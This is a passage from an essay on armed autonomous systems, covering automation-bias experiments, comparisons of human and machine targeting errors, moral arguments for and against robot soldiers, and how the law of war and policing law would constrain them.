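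Bad weather has a similar effect. Military Times cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, on Maven, the software that US Central Command later used in the war with Iran. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.

These figures don't show whether the analysts worked in the same bad conditions, or how many of Maven's errors were misses and how many were false alarms. False alarms are more dangerous, because software that mistakes four buses in ten for tanks could kill a great many people, whereas overlooking four tanks in ten hinders its own side. The figures are also at least two years old, so Maven may well do better now, but newer public figures for military recognition software are hard to find.

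Ukrainian drone makers know this kind of software well, and all those that spoke to Military Times said they leave the final decision to strike to an operator. They would probably tell a newspaper that whether or not it was true. Still, they have a strong commercial reason to offer drones that need no operator, since jamming often cuts the link between operator and drone.

### One operator and sixteen missiles

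Leaving the decision to an operator helps only if the operator has time to make it. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, tested this with a simulation of the newer Tomahawk, which a controller can redirect in flight. She had 42 Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles using two screens, one with a map of the missiles and targets and the other with a table of possible changes and a chat box.

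With 16 missiles, the operators performed significantly worse on three measures. Their performance began to decline once they were busy about 70% of the time. Air traffic controllers show a similar drop when they go from handling 10 or 11 aircraft to 17.

The chat box caused trouble that nobody had planned to study. Cummings (2004) reports in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that trainers repeatedly told the operators that redirecting missiles came first and answering messages last. Many answered every message anyway, even when warned that a missile urgently needed a new target. Those still typing ten seconds after such a warning had lower overall scores.

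Chatting correlated moderately with the scores (−0.29), accounting for only about a twelfth of the variation in them. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory. It can't establish that chatting caused the poor scores, because the operators chose how much to chat, and weaker operators may have preferred the easier task.

The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike, according to Cummings and Guerlain in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. At 12 missiles each, that would take 11 operators. Each operator might handle more if a computer recommended which missile to divert. Cummings and Guerlain tested this on 64 engineering students, using printed sketches of the screen, some of which highlighted a suggested answer. They concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance, and the designers kept it to a minimum for choosing which missile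 to divert.

Their reasoning applies beyond missiles. A computer can quickly rule out every missile that lacks the fuel to reach a new target, but it can't allow for an intelligence agency's warning that another target may appear in an hour unless somebody has entered the warning. An operator used to accepting the computer's choice may stop asking what it has left out.

In 2025 the US Air Force held an experiment in which AI software proposed ways to attack targets, and some of its plans would not have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that Major General Robert Claude, an officer involved, gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. The software also produced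 more plans in less time, which leaves a reviewer with more to check.

### When the machine disagrees

An operator with enough time may still follow a machine that is wrong. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on machines automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been thoroughly tested, and whether the advice was right.

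People changed 23% of their answers. Random advice would contradict the first answer about half the time, and hardly anyone changes an answer that the adviser supports. So people probably changed their answer in nearly half of the cases where the adviser disagreed.

Knowledge of AI made a modest difference to how often people changed their answers when the advice came from an AI. Those with the least background changed about 20% of their answers, those in the middle about 25%, and those with the most about 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

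Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were bad at the task. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they got 53% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, chose a task that people could do fairly well. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for less than a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. After a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, but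 nobody told the participants that its answers were random.

In the laboratory, 135 people were right 72% of the time before they heard from the robot. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed 67% of their answers when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and a plain machine that answered in a text box had almost as much influence as a humanoid that talked and gestured.

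Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants' reasoning may have been sound. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 85% of the time. If both figures are correct, then when the two disagree, the robot is more than twice as likely as the person to be right, so it makes sense to defer to it. The participants' mistake was believing that the robot was any good, and they couldn't discover this because the experiment never told them whether they had been right. Soldiers sometimes lack this feedback too, since they may not learn for weeks whom a strike killed.

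People seem warier of a machine's advice on moral questions. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who faced military dilemmas received advice from a robot or a person, and many questioned the robot's right to an opinion. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the advice blindly, but people may follow advice more than they realise, so their own accounts are weaker evidence than their behaviour. Also, a machine that labels a figure "armed" doesn't appear to be giving moral advice, even though the label may determine whether somebody shoots.

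### Cadets and civilians

Most of the people in these experiments had no military training. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that the cadets followed 8% of the AI's wrong recommendations and the civilians 18%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the civilians.

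The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of all rounds with AI advice. Only about half the advice was correct, so both groups would have rejected around nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The count apparently includes people who were right from the start and so had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets better judges of advice, but accept that they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets weren't randomly assigned to a military education, and they volunteered for the experiment in return for a little course credit. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, by which time far more people had used AI.

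These studies allow a rough estimate of how many of a machine's errors a human check would catch. To catch an error, a person has to judge correctly before the machine gives its answer and then stick to that judgment.

| Out of 100 wrong recommendations | People right at first | Right at first, but then give in | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young civilians, aircraft task | 52 | 18 | 34 |
| West Point cadets, aircraft task | 77 | 8 | 69 |
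| Laboratory participants, missile task | 72 | 42 | 30 |
| Online participants, missile task | 65 | 44 | 21 |

The estimates are crude. For the aircraft task, the first column uses scores from the practice rounds, which were easier than the real ones. For the missile task, the table assumes that people reversed right and wrong answers equally often. In fact, they reversed right answers somewhat less often, so they would have caught a few more errors than the table shows.

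The cadets caught about 35 more errors per hundred than the civilians. Roughly 25 of those came from recognising the aircraft better, and only about 10 from being more willing to overrule the machine. If this holds elsewhere, an army that wants its supervisors to catch errors should first teach them to recognise targets without the machine, since warning them not to trust it too much would probably help less.

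### How often people shoot the wrong person

It is fair to compare a robot guard with real people, who make mistakes. The best-known experiments on human shooting errors began with a simple video game that Joshua Correll and three colleagues published in 2002. The game shows pictures of Black men and white men against busy backgrounds, each holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. Players press one button to shoot and another to hold fire.

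In the first experiment, players shot armed men faster when the men were Black, and decided to spare unarmed men faster when the men were white. When the researchers shortened the time limit in the second experiment, the bias also appeared in players' errors. A player's own prejudice did not predict the size of the bias, but awareness of the stereotype that Black men are dangerous did. In a later sample from the general public, Black and white players showed about the same bias.

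Police officers do better, though it is unclear by how much. In 2007 Correll and others found that officers were faster and more accurate than members of the public. The officers' reaction times showed racial bias, but only the public needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white one. In 2016 Lois James and colleagues tested 80 officers with realistic video scenes and found the opposite of the usual bias. The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects.

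James's scenes were much more lifelike than Correll's pictures, so her result deserves weight. But officers in a simulator know that researchers are watching, and many will have guessed what the study was about. Neither kind of experiment establishes how the same officers behave on the street at night.

In another experiment, Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former policeman, sent officers into a simulated call about a trespasser, who pulled a phone from his pocket. The dispatcher had wrongly told some officers that the man seemed to have a gun, and they were about twice as likely to shoot him as officers who had no such warning. The officers at Kenwood did not shoot, but Taylor's result suggests that a false alert from gun-detection software could also make a human error more likely.

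People make many more mistakes in these games when the time limit is well under a second than when it is five seconds, so the researcher in effect chooses the error rate by setting the limit. Neither a robot guard nor a remote operator has to shoot in self-defence, so both can often take five seconds to decide.

### The same task for people and machines

A fair comparison would give people and software the same scenes and the same time to answer, and count false alarms and misses separately. In a report on testing AI for the Air Force, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect users to judge an AI system against how well the job was done before the system was introduced. For a robot guard, that means comparing it with the site's current guards, including when they are tired.

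Boone and Steinberg cite a brief study from the 1980s which indicated that people watching a screen could detect ships from much farther away than software that looked for hot spots. In simulations with ship silhouettes, the filters they proposed for infrared seekers detected targets about as well as people had in earlier experiments. Software may therefore have caught up with people long ago at detecting objects, at least against a plain background, but the Maven figures suggest that in 2024 it was still worse at identifying them.

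People and software also fail in different situations, which averages don't show. A guard misses more after half an hour at a screen, while software doesn't tire but may fail the first time it snows. The two together can therefore do better than either alone, if the guard doesn't simply copy the software.

No public trial seems to have compared how police officers and recognition software judge the same shoot-or-don't-shoot scenes. Such a trial would not be hard to run, since police trainers already have the videos. Until someone runs one, any claim that a robot would shoot fewer or more innocent people than an officer would is a guess.

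### From the laboratory to the guard post

Experiments are good at identifying causes. In Holbrook's study, the robot disagreed at random, so any other differences between the cases of disagreement and agreement, such as how difficult the pictures were, were due to chance. If people reversed far more answers when the robot disagreed, the disagreement must have caused the increase. An accident inquiry can't test causes this way. Investigators can establish that the Patriot crew believed their computer when it classified a British Tornado as a missile, but they can't repeat the event with a different message on the screen.

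The experimental percentages don't carry over to a real guard post, however. The West Point test took about 12 minutes, nobody's life depended on it, and about half the advice was wrong. A machine that was wrong that often would never go into service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People who supervise a very reliable machine may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than the cadets did.

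Even so, a reliable machine leaves fewer errors uncaught overall. If a machine is wrong once in ten times and people catch 69% of its errors, about 3% of its decisions will be uncaught errors. If it is wrong once in a thousand times and people catch only 21%, the share falls to about 0.08%. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the machine, and the person supervising it adds little protection.

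A real operator may also have much less time per decision. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in a US Army corps, using Maven, matched the targeting work that took more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the workload was comparable, each person was responsible for a hundred times as much. No experiment described here tested people under that kind of load for weeks.

The aircraft experiments also did not test what happens when the machine gives no advice. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the results don't cover cases like Antioch High School, where the software raised no alarm.

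The accident record has the opposite weakness, since it comes from real use but seldom includes errors that somebody caught. Experiments include those errors too, and the cadets' results show that a human check can stop most errors under good conditions. Training alone doesn't guarantee those conditions. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

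The experiments, like the accidents, suggest that a check works much better when the person making it has an independent source of information. In the rounds where Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias, a careful person could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In Holbrook's experiment the symbol had vanished, and participants had only a faint memory to compare with the robot's answer. A guard who sees only a box marked "armed" around a figure is in much the same position as the Patriot crew with their symbol on a screen. If he can zoom in on the hands, or call out and hear a reply, he has a better chance of noticing that the machine is wrong.

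## Moral arguments for and against machines that use force

If a fair test one day showed that robot guards shot fewer innocent people than human guards did, some people would conclude that armies and police forces ought to use them. Others would say that a machine should still never decide whether somebody dies. More tests would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether using the robots is right, not how well they work.

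### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

The best-known case for such machines comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army has helped to fund. His argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) runs roughly as follows:

1. Wars will go on, and armies will use autonomous robots in them.
2. Soldiers under fire make mistakes and commit crimes, despite their training.
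3. A robot feels no fear or anger and need not shoot to protect itself.
4. Engineers will eventually be able to build a robot that follows the laws of war better than soldiers do.
5. Such a robot would kill fewer civilians, even if it sometimes broke the rules.
6. A robot has to do better than soldiers, but it need not be perfect.

It follows that armies should try to build such a robot and, if they succeed, prefer it to soldiers. The sixth premise is moral, while the other five are factual claims that evidence can support or refute.

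Arkin's evidence for the soldiers' failings comes mainly from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had needlessly hit or kicked civilians or damaged their property, and those who were very angry were about twice as likely to have done so. Seventeen percent thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. The report supports the claim that anger leads to abuse, but most of its findings concern attitudes, beatings and property, so they don't show how many wrongful shootings a calmer shooter would have prevented.

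The point about self-protection is stronger, because people make more shooting errors when they have less time, and a robot that can risk being shot at has more time. Arkin also hopes that robots would avoid the mistake of the *Vincennes* crew, who expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit. But programmers can build expectations into software too. The Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile because its programmers had defined enemy missiles too broadly.

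Feelings also hold people back from killing. Arkin himself cites wartime interviews in which only 15% of 400 American soldiers said they had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned those interviews, but if the findings are even partly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and their reluctance has probably spared some harmless people. *Crimes of Dispassion*, a reply to writers who expect robots to be more humane, adds that people find killing easier once it is authorised and routine, and that autonomous weapons make it more so. A robot won't take revenge on a village, but it will follow an order to fire on a crowd unless somebody has built it to refuse, and Arkin admits that armies may not want that.

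He acknowledges that his laboratory had tested only a prototype, in simulation, and lists telling fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says robots will outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and wants robots used only alongside soldiers, in narrow situations, in wars between states. Citing him in support of an armed robot in a school goes far beyond what he proposed.

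### Telling civilians from fighters

In early 2008 Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, said he saw no way for autonomous robots to tell fighters from civilians. According to Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*, computers at the time could not pick out a cow in a barnyard scene. Sharkey wanted a worldwide ban on such robots until they could comply with the rules protecting civilians.

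Software now finds cows easily, so that example is out of date. The objection still applies in another form, because even a perfect picture may not show who is a legitimate target. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) points out that men in some countries carry rifles as a matter of honour, and that an old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. A badly wounded soldier can look much like one lying in ambush. A warship that is barely afloat, with its whole crew pumping out water, may give the same radar echo as one about to attack.

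Sparrow thought a computer would need something like human intelligence to judge such cases. He wrote before AI models could discuss what is happening in a photograph, and may have underestimated them. But he accepts much of Arkin's reply, which is to restrict where robots fight. Few civilians own submarines, and tanks and military aircraft look different from anything civilians use. Sparrow says robots might even be more reliable than people in such settings, though recognising an enemy who has surrendered or is helpless would still be hard.

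Some engineers would have the robot ask a person whenever it is unsure. Sparrow objects that a machine that can't be trusted to judge a case can't be trusted to notice that the case is difficult. The Air Force's experimental targeting program had this fault, since its confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

### Is "better than soldiers" good enough?

Sparrow's more basic objection is to Arkin's standard. Suppose soldiers in some war carelessly kill three civilians for every ten fighters. A soldier who carelessly kills only two for every ten has still done wrong, and his comrades' worse conduct does not excuse him. Sparrow argues that when innocent lives are at stake, the standard is perfection, and that only someone who cares about nothing but the number of dead would send out a robot that is bound to fall short of it.

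This argument is convincing about crimes, which any soldier can refrain from committing, but less so about honest mistakes, which no soldier can always avoid. A commander who sends tired 19-year-olds on patrol knows that one of them will eventually shoot the wrong person. If a known error rate rules out the robot, it seems to rule out the patrol too.

Defenders of robots sometimes add that civilians in a war zone would choose the robot, since it is less likely to kill them. Sparrow answers that an army can't obtain real consent by offering people a choice between two threats to their lives. He is right that the civilians' preference wouldn't excuse the attack. But if the attack will happen anyway, their preference seems a good reason to use the safer weapon.

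### Who is responsible for a wrongful death

In an earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers who that could be in this case. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they can't predict what a machine will do once it learns from experience. The officer who launched the aircraft didn't control its choice. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

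Sparrow compares such machines with child soldiers, who act for themselves but can't fully answer for what they do. An army could still hold the officer responsible, but it would be punishing him for something he couldn't control.

Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among many people and can do the same for autonomous weapons. Arkin would treat the robot like any other weapon, with a human always responsible for its use. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, start from the same theory of just war as Sparrow but deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

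The moral arguments depend heavily on the kind of machine. Sparrow is concerned with machines that have something like beliefs and goals of their own, and he says that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A sentry gun that shoots whatever crosses a line has no goals, so the people who set the rule and switched the gun on are responsible for what follows, much as they would be for a shell they fired that landed short.

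Responsibility can also go unaccepted or be disputed when no robot is involved. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school in Minab, and Taiwanese authorities disagreed over whether the sailors or the navy were more to blame for the accidental launch. A robot would give an institution one more thing to blame, which is a good reason to name the responsible officer before anyone switches it on.

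### Dignity and the decision to kill

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, holds that nobody may take a life without an informed human decision about that life, in every case. He separates whether a machine should make life-and-death decisions at all from whether it could make them well, so his case doesn't rest on robots making mistakes. He applies this to police, border guards and building guards as well as to armies.

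To the objection that keeping the choice with a person would lead to more deaths, Asaro replies that if software ever identifies civilians better than soldiers do, it can advise the soldier, who then makes a better decision. Remote control likewise removes the soldier's fear for his own life while leaving the choice to him. Together these give an army most of what Arkin hopes for. Neither works when there is no time to consult a person or no communications link, and experiments on automation bias suggest that a person who receives advice may simply follow it. Asaro recognizes this danger, and he considers a badly trained operator who quickly approves a stream of targets hardly better than an automaton.

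Christof Heyns, then the UN's special investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that "machines lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people (JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*). The idea is that the decision to kill should be made by someone who understands what it means to die and considers that before acting.

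Cruise missiles pose a problem for this view. Sparrow tries to explain the view with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that, even in war, whatever we do to a person must be aimed at him as a person. A robot can't have that attitude, but an officer who sends a cruise missile to coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom he will kill. Sparrow asks why, if that officer can still respect his enemies, an officer who sends a robot can't.

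Sparrow therefore retreats to a weaker argument. What counts as disrespect depends partly on social custom. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no pain, yet armies treat it as a crime. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill a man treats him like vermin, and that while they feel this way, doing so insults his humanity. A published response, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Amanda Sharkey (2018), who is critical of autonomous weapons, notes that other weapons also offend dignity and advises opponents not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

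People who grow up with armed robots may feel no horror at them. The critics are also less independent of one another than they seem, since Asaro, Sparrow and Noel Sharkey helped found the same campaign group in 2009. Still, part of Asaro's argument doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. A person can explain himself to a human guard, who is able to see that the rule doesn't fit his case, but he can't persuade a machine that fires by rule.

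### Force that costs the user nothing

A government that risks no soldiers may go to war more readily. Asaro and Sparrow both expect this, though Sparrow says the objection applies to every long-range weapon, including drones with human pilots. Even Dennis Gormley, a missile specialist sceptical of robot scares, supplied an example when he told Scientific American that drones allowed quick strikes that had been impossible before. The magazine mentions the CIA's killing of six suspected al-Qaeda members in a car in Yemen in 2002.

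Truthdig's *Killer Robots Pose Potential Problems for Future Policing* says that robots could reduce police use of force, since an officer who is out of danger has less need for it, but could also increase it, since distance may make force easier to use. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the site that police already tend to overuse Tasers because officers expect the weapons to do little harm.

If police used robots more often, the extra use could cancel out any gain in accuracy. Suppose a robot makes half as many fatal mistakes per confrontation as an officer, but police send it into three times as many confrontations. The number of wrongful deaths would rise by half. Arkin compares a robot and a soldier in the same situation, so he leaves out the situations that arise only because the robot exists.

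### From missiles to robots

The argument from missiles to armed robots works only if the robot resembles the missile in whatever makes the missile acceptable.

| Weapon | Who chose the target | Object or person | How well people know the surroundings | How long the choice stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile sent to a building | Planners | Object, perhaps with people inside | Well, if their records are current | Until the building's use or occupants change |
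| Missile that searches the sea | Software, within an area an officer chose | Object with a crew | Roughly, since other ships may sail in | Perhaps an hour |
| Sentry gun that fires by itself in a closed zone | Software, under a rule set in advance | Person | Well, as long as nobody harmless enters | Until somebody harmless enters |
| Robot that fires by itself at a shooting | Software | Person in a crowd | Badly | Seconds |

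A missile that searches the sea is a much better precedent for a robot that picks its own targets than a missile sent to a building, because its software selects the ship, whereas people picked the building. Calling a ship an object makes little moral difference, since 47 men died on the *Eilat*. Anyone who thinks it always wrong for software to select what a weapon destroys has to object to these missiles as well. Sparrow mentions other borderline cases, such as the US Air Force's LOCAAS, which was meant to search 33 square miles for launchers and armoured vehicles and choose one of three warhead settings for whatever it found.

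This weakens the contrast between missiles and robots, but it doesn't prove that either is acceptable. Sparrow observes that the comparison may leave people more uneasy about the older weapons. Such unease probably helped persuade the US Navy to withdraw the anti-ship Tomahawk. An area-searching missile is easiest to defend when an officer knows the area contains almost nothing but enemy warships. It is also easier to defend because a warship in a war remains a warship whatever its crew are thinking, while whether a man at a fence is a threat depends on what he intends.

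A gun that shoots anyone who crosses a line is more like an anti-personnel mine than a cruise missile, because the gun and the mine both kill by a rule set in advance, regardless of who comes along. Sparrow thinks mines show contempt for life because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, and most countries have renounced them. The gun is better than a mine in that it can warn people, it may recognise raised hands, and somebody can turn it off. But comparing it to cruise missiles, as some of its defenders do, makes it look more acceptable than comparing it to mines would.

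Armed guard and police robots differ most from missiles at a shooting, where nobody can choose the target beforehand and nearly everyone in the building is harmless. In Arvada, a murderer held the rifle first, and soon afterwards Johnny Hurley, who had just shot him, was holding it. Targeting the man with the rifle would have been correct only while the murderer held it.

An armed robot does have one advantage over a cruise missile, which is that it can check the target at the moment it fires, while the missile may rely on a record that is years out of date. A weapon that could recognise a playground and turn away might have spared the school in Minab. This is a good argument for letting weapons call off attacks that people have ordered, but not for letting them start attacks.

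### A robot can wait

A robot on the ground can wait, block a doorway, call out, use something less harmful than a bullet, or let itself be destroyed. Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy, and it is the best part of his proposal. It gives robots an advantage over frightened people, and over cruise missiles, which soon run out of fuel in flight and can do nothing to a target except hit it.

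Armed robots are supposed to be safer because they can hold their fire, but a robot with time to wait can usually ask a person what to do. If it has to act at once, it loses that safety advantage. That leaves two main cases for letting a robot act alone: when its link to a person has failed, and when its force is mild enough for mistakes to be tolerable.

#### Guards

A robot that protects only a fence, a depot or itself should allow the damage rather than kill an intruder. A stolen generator or a wrecked robot is not worth the life of somebody who might be lost or trying to surrender. The robot can film the intruder, shine a light on him, warn him and block his path while a person decides whether to do more.

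Automatic fire is easiest to justify when an armed force is attacking and there are people behind the fence to protect, particularly if the gun is firing at vehicles. A commander who switches a gun to automatic during such an attack, for a limited time and over ground he knows to be clear, is doing roughly what a ship's crew do with the Phalanx. He has judged that an attack is under way and can answer for that judgement. When a gun is left on automatic for years without an attack, nobody has made that judgement, and the next person it detects is likely to be harmless.

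A failed communications link alone shouldn't switch a gun to firing without human input, because links also fail in storms. A commander could authorise the switch beforehand for a night when he has good reason to expect an assault.

#### Police

Police can't clear a school or a shopping mall of everyone but the attacker before they act. In the earlier example of 1,700 pupils, the software flagged an average of 1.7 harmless pupils and 0.9 attackers. Suppose a machine shot everyone it flagged, every shot killed, and stopping the attacker saved three lives. On average, the machine would save 2.7 lives and kill 1.7 harmless pupils. Anyone who counted only deaths would have to approve, but hardly any parent or police officer would. Sparrow's complaint about Arkin's standard is strongest in this case, since nobody thinks the police may shoot children at random because fewer people would die overall.

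Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems (AWS) during domestic law enforcement*, concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in policing. He was more open to machines under meaningful human control, but thought the police controlling them should meet a higher standard of responsibility. That standard suits remote-controlled robots well, because the officer at the controls isn't in danger and so has less excuse for shooting early.

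If the same machine used a milder weapon, such as pepper gel, stopping the attacker would leave one or two pupils with burning eyes. Many people would accept that during a massacre, but they would be much less likely to accept it on an ordinary school day, when almost every alert is false. According to Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014), Heyns also warned that weapons sold as "less lethal" have killed people, and that officials may rely on the label instead of checking whether they are using too much force.

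A police robot could do some things by itself with little moral difficulty, such as following a suspect with a camera or driving between a gunman and the people he is shooting at. Blocking the wrong person would still do some harm, because that person might be trying to escape, but the robot could move aside as soon as somebody noticed the mistake.

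## Legal rules in war and in policing

The law sets different limits on killing for soldiers in a war and for police. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, but a police officer who shot a sleeping murderer would probably go to prison. The limits on an armed robot would depend on where and in what circumstances it was used, even if its software stayed the same.

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, lets armed forces attack enemy fighters and military objects at almost any time, subject to three duties. Distinction means they may not attack civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality means the harm they expect to do to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Precaution means they must do what is feasible to check the target, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. They also may not attack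 fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

Human rights law starts from the right to life and treats killing as a last resort. The United Nations' 1990 principles on police use of firearms allow officers to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers must normally identify themselves and give a warning first. Proportionality in policing also requires officers to weigh the harm to the suspect himself, whereas in war nobody has to weigh an enemy fighter's life against the advantage of killing him.

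| Situation | Law of war (enemy fighter) | Human rights law (suspect) |
|---|---|---|
| He is asleep | May be attacked | Must be arrested |
| He runs away | May be attacked | May be killed only if his escape endangers lives and nothing milder will stop him |
| He surrenders | May not be attacked | May not be attacked |
| It is unclear who he is | Must be treated as a civilian | May be killed only on an honest belief, with good reason, that he threatens life |

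### One robot, first at a base and then in a school

Suppose a robot with cameras, a loudspeaker and a rifle guards the gate of an air base during a war, and a man in enemy uniform approaches with a rifle. Unless he is surrendering or badly hurt, the base commander may lawfully have him shot without warning him or finding out what he intends. The robot has to identify him as an enemy soldier, which is easier than recognising his intentions. But a soldier who has come to defect is therefore also a lawful target until he shows it.

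A boy who cuts through a guarded fence to steal fuel is a civilian, and most lawyers would say that theft for his own use does not make him a fighter. The guards therefore have to treat him as police would, even during a war. Different law applies to an enemy fighter breaking through the same fence, so the owner of a robot guard needs it to tell the two apart.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, which protects civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters. The ICRC is less worried about weapons that attack tanks, warships or military radars, which are military "by nature". A bus is different because an army may use it and then return it to civilian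 use before the weapon strikes.

The same robot in a school where a pupil is shooting would have to follow the rules for police. While the pupil is firing, police may kill him if nothing milder would stop him in time. If he drops the rifle and runs out among the fleeing pupils, as the Parkland gunman did, they generally may not kill him. An enemy soldier who did the same would remain a target. A robot that kept its wartime settings could therefore identify the right person and still kill him unlawfully.

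The ICRC warns that police might end up using anti-personnel autonomous weapons too if anyone develops them, and thinks such use would probably violate human rights law. A machine that fires when its sensors match a profile has not established that force is absolutely necessary at that moment. A robot could conceivably test for this by warning a gunman, trying pepper gel and watching for a dropped weapon, but it would have to do far more than recognise a target.

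### Guards in peacetime

A soldier who guards a base in peacetime works under human rights law and his own country's law, much as a police officer does. Being a soldier doesn't change this, because there are no enemy fighters for him to attack.

Courts have already ruled on automatic weapons at a border. In the 1970s East Germany fitted parts of its border fence with devices that fired steel fragments when somebody touched a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted senior East German officials over deaths at the border, and in 2001 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions of three of them. The judges held that mines and self-firing devices, because they acted automatically and indiscriminately, had flagrantly violated East Germany's own constitution. Those devices mostly threatened people who were trying to leave, so the case does not settle how a court would treat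 a gun that guards a missile base. But it does show that courts can hold senior officials responsible for weapons that fire automatically.

American rules are somewhat looser for the most dangerous sites. Pentagon policy allows guards to use deadly force to protect assets such as nuclear weapons, as well as people. A defender of the policy could say that keeping a warhead from a thief also saves lives. At the Korean border, lawyers can argue over whether the rules of war or of policing apply when there is no fighting, because the 1953 armistice was never followed by a peace treaty.

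Human rights courts also look at how an operation was planned. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group. Their superiors had told them that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and there was no bomb in the car. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what they were told, but it found against Britain by ten votes to nine, partly because the planners had not allowed for their intelligence being wrong.

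A police force that sent an armed robot to respond to a software alert that no one had checked would be open to the same criticism. It would not be enough for the force to say that the robot had followed its instructions.

### How the Pentagon approves a weapon

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all have to agree. Before the weapon enters service, they review it again, with the head of acquisition in place of the head of research. The developers have to show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon also has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator. The deputy secretary can waive the senior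 review in cases of urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which include fire-and-forget missiles according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), do not need this review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, such as the Phalanx gun when it shoots at missiles. The directive does not cover mines.

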